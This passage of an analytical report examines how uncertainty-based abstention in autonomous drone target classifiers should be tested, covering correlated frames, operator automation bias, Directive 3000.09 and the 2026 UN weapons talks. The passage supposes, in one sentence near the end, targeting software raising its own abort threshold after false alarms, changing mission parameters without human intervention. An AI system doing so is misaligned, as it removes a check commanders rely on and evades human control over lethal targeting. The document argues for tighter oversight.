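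The test objects should come from places, seasons and sensors that the developer used neither for training nor for choosing the threshold. Results should be reported separately for each condition, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. If four-fifths of the unfamiliar objects were photographed in summer and the rest in snow, catch rates of 99% in summer and 79% in snow would average 95%.

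The report should also list every unfamiliar object that all members confidently gave the same target label, because disagreement can't reveal those errors.

Successive video frames are not independent evidence. They mostly show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle. If the correlation between errors in any two frames is ρ, then n frames are worth about this many independent ones when estimating an error rate:

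n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, 150 frames provide about as much information as 1.1 independent frames. Treating correlated frames as independent can also distort claims about safety. If an unfamiliar object has a 5% chance of passing in any one frame, its chance of passing in all five of five independent frames is about 3 in 10 million. If its shape causes the same error from every angle, the chance is still 5%. Developers should therefore count vehicles and whole approaches instead of frames.

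False alarms can also build up over an approach. Suppose the software aborts as soon as one frame exceeds the threshold, and each frame of a real target has a 20% chance of doing so. Over five frames, the software would abort on 67% of real targets if the frames were independent and 20% if they were fully dependent. The true rate probably lies between the two, and measuring it requires a test of the complete abort rule.

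### What happens after a warning

The developer has to decide before the flight how the software will respond to high uncertainty. The software can ask an operator only while the link works, so it also needs a default for when nobody answers. It could continue unless someone objects, or abort unless someone confirms. If it continues by default, a weapon whose link is jammed could strike any of the 95 flagged objects that the network had labelled as targets. Without a link, the warning is useful only if the software aborts by default. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike reportedly had no human pilot, so there would have been no operator to object.

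Software should treat a missing or invalid uncertainty score as a high one. The calculation may finish late, an ensemble member may crash, or an export error may produce a score of zero for every image. If the software treated any of these failures as "no warning", it would continue even though the check had failed.

Reviewers should ask how the weapon physically aborts, since it needs enough time to turn away and a safe way to end the flight. If it may look for another target after abstaining, each new object is another chance for error, so the tests should cover the whole search. The weapon or a ground station should also record the images, each ensemble member's output, the threshold and the software version so investigators can reconstruct the decision.

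The threshold needs protection because it may be a single number in a settings file, and a crew annoyed by 180 false alarms could raise it between flights. The reviewer should know who may change it and what tests must follow each change.

### How operators might use a displayed score

A displayed score may change what operators do, so testing the software alone is not enough. In the example with 100 unfamiliar objects, about two in three warnings are false. With 10 unfamiliar objects, about nineteen in twenty are. Operators may learn to dismiss the warnings. If they override half of the correct ones, the share of unfamiliar objects stopped falls from 95% to about 48%, while the software's test results stay the same.

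Workload may have the same effect on them. At 10 seconds per warning, checking 275 warnings takes 46 minutes and checking 383 takes 64. They may have less than 10 seconds when a drone is approaching a target.

A low uncertainty score can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it. If the network confidently labels a combine harvester "tank", a "low uncertainty" score next to the label appears to confirm it, although both come from the same software. An operator who saw only the image might have examined it more carefully.

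How the score is displayed also matters, because a mutual information of 0.29 means nothing to most people. "In tests, 12 of 100 detections with this score were wrong" is easier to understand, but it holds only for the mix of objects in those tests. In a district with more unfamiliar vehicles, the error rate could be much higher.

These are predictions about behaviour, so the developer should test them. Trained operators could judge the same recorded approaches with and without the score, under realistic time limits. Some recordings should show harvesters that the software fails to flag. The results should include how many wrong strikes the operators approved, how many valid ones they refused and how long they took to decide. If operators approve strikes on more of the unflagged harvesters when they can see the score, displaying it makes that error more common, even if their overall accuracy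 improves.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy covers many of these checks in general terms. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational tests. It also requires further testing after a system changes, which matters for a drone whose developer retrains the network on field data.

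The directive's rule on ending engagements, described earlier, does not require an uncertainty score or set a threshold. The confidence it requires is a judgment people make from evidence about the whole weapon, and a classifier's output of 0.95 cannot replace that judgment. But if a developer uses an uncertainty score to decide when to end an engagement, the tests must also cover that trigger.

The directive was still under review in early September 2026, so a reviewer should check which version applies.

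### The UN talks of 2026

Negotiators have discussed similar requirements under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. An expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the report the following week, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but doesn't decide whether it would be binding.

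The group describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do, not by its intended purpose. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the report's adoption that the description covers a system that itself chooses which objects to engage within a class of targets. A drone sent to find tanks would appear to fit if a classifier decides which vehicles are tanks.

The final text is weaker than the draft on matters relevant to uncertainty. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes draft provisions on testing in realistic and variable operational environments. The draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*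 (2026), the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also drops references to design and development, the stages at which engineers choose an uncertainty method and test its threshold. Human Rights Watch says states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text.

The wording was general even before those cuts. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, called for testing, understandable interfaces, operator training and measures against automation bias, but did not mention uncertainty estimates. The chair's summary of the adopted report and Human Rights Watch's account of it don't mention them either.

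Two provisions in that draft would still have affected abstention rules. One was that a weapon should not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Software that raised its own threshold after too many false alarms might have breached it. The other called for legal review of modifications with a significant effect on target identification, selection or engagement. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, wanted the word "significant" removed because it could allow overly permissive readings. A threshold change illustrates the problem because it can look trivial and still quadruple the number of unfamiliar objects that pass, as in the example above.

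The CCW's review conference in November gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Under consensus rules, any one country can block a decision, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference's outcome therefore gives a reviewer no new binding standard, and neither article mentions uncertainty estimates.

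### Does onboard abstention support human control?

The argument that abstention preserves human control starts from what the commander approves before launch. After seeing how the weapon performed in tests, the commander approves an attack on a certain type of target, in a certain area and for a limited time. If the score rises when conditions differ from those in the tests, abstaining when it is high keeps the attack closer to what the commander approved. When jamming has cut the link to the operator, the alternative may be a weapon with no check.

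Some states' views of control leave room for this argument. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group that references to control and human judgment should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. The United States has consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Supporters of stricter rules also accept part of the premise. The ICRC considers predictable and reliable targeting functions essential to meaningful control, and Stop Killer Robots similarly links predictability to understanding a weapon's effects.

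The weak point is the assumption that the score will rise outside tested conditions. In public tests it often does, but much less reliably for unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. A developer's claim that abstention limits a weapon to tested conditions is therefore justified only for the kinds of change on which the complete rule has worked.

Opponents argue that a number can't replace human judgment about people and context, even if the classifier is right. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and returns to civilian use before the strike. Every member of an ensemble could correctly label it "bus", and the attack could still be unlawful. The ICRC also warns about wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. A better-calibrated vehicle classifier would not solve these problems, because its score measures doubt about the label, not whether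 the law protects the person or object.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations. When the software is uncertain, it can abstain and refer the case to that person if the communications link works. Abstention doesn't help when the software confidently mistakes a bus for a target.

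The two positions are closer for targets such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives by their nature. Class is a better guide to legal status for these targets than for a bus, and the ICRC judges the risk of hitting a protected object to be significantly lower. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to such targets. Under that restriction, a score that reliably separated tanks from harvesters would address much of the remaining risk, though not the risk of attacking a crew that is trying to surrender.

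Better classification would not settle the dispute over whether trust in a rule that ends doubtful attacks leads people to use the weapon more freely. If their use stays the same, the rule can only prevent strikes. But suppose it prevents 40% of wrong strikes, and commanders respond by approving twice as many flights. Wrong strikes then rise by 20%, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. To detect this, a reviewer would need records of where and how often commanders used the weapon before and after they received the score.
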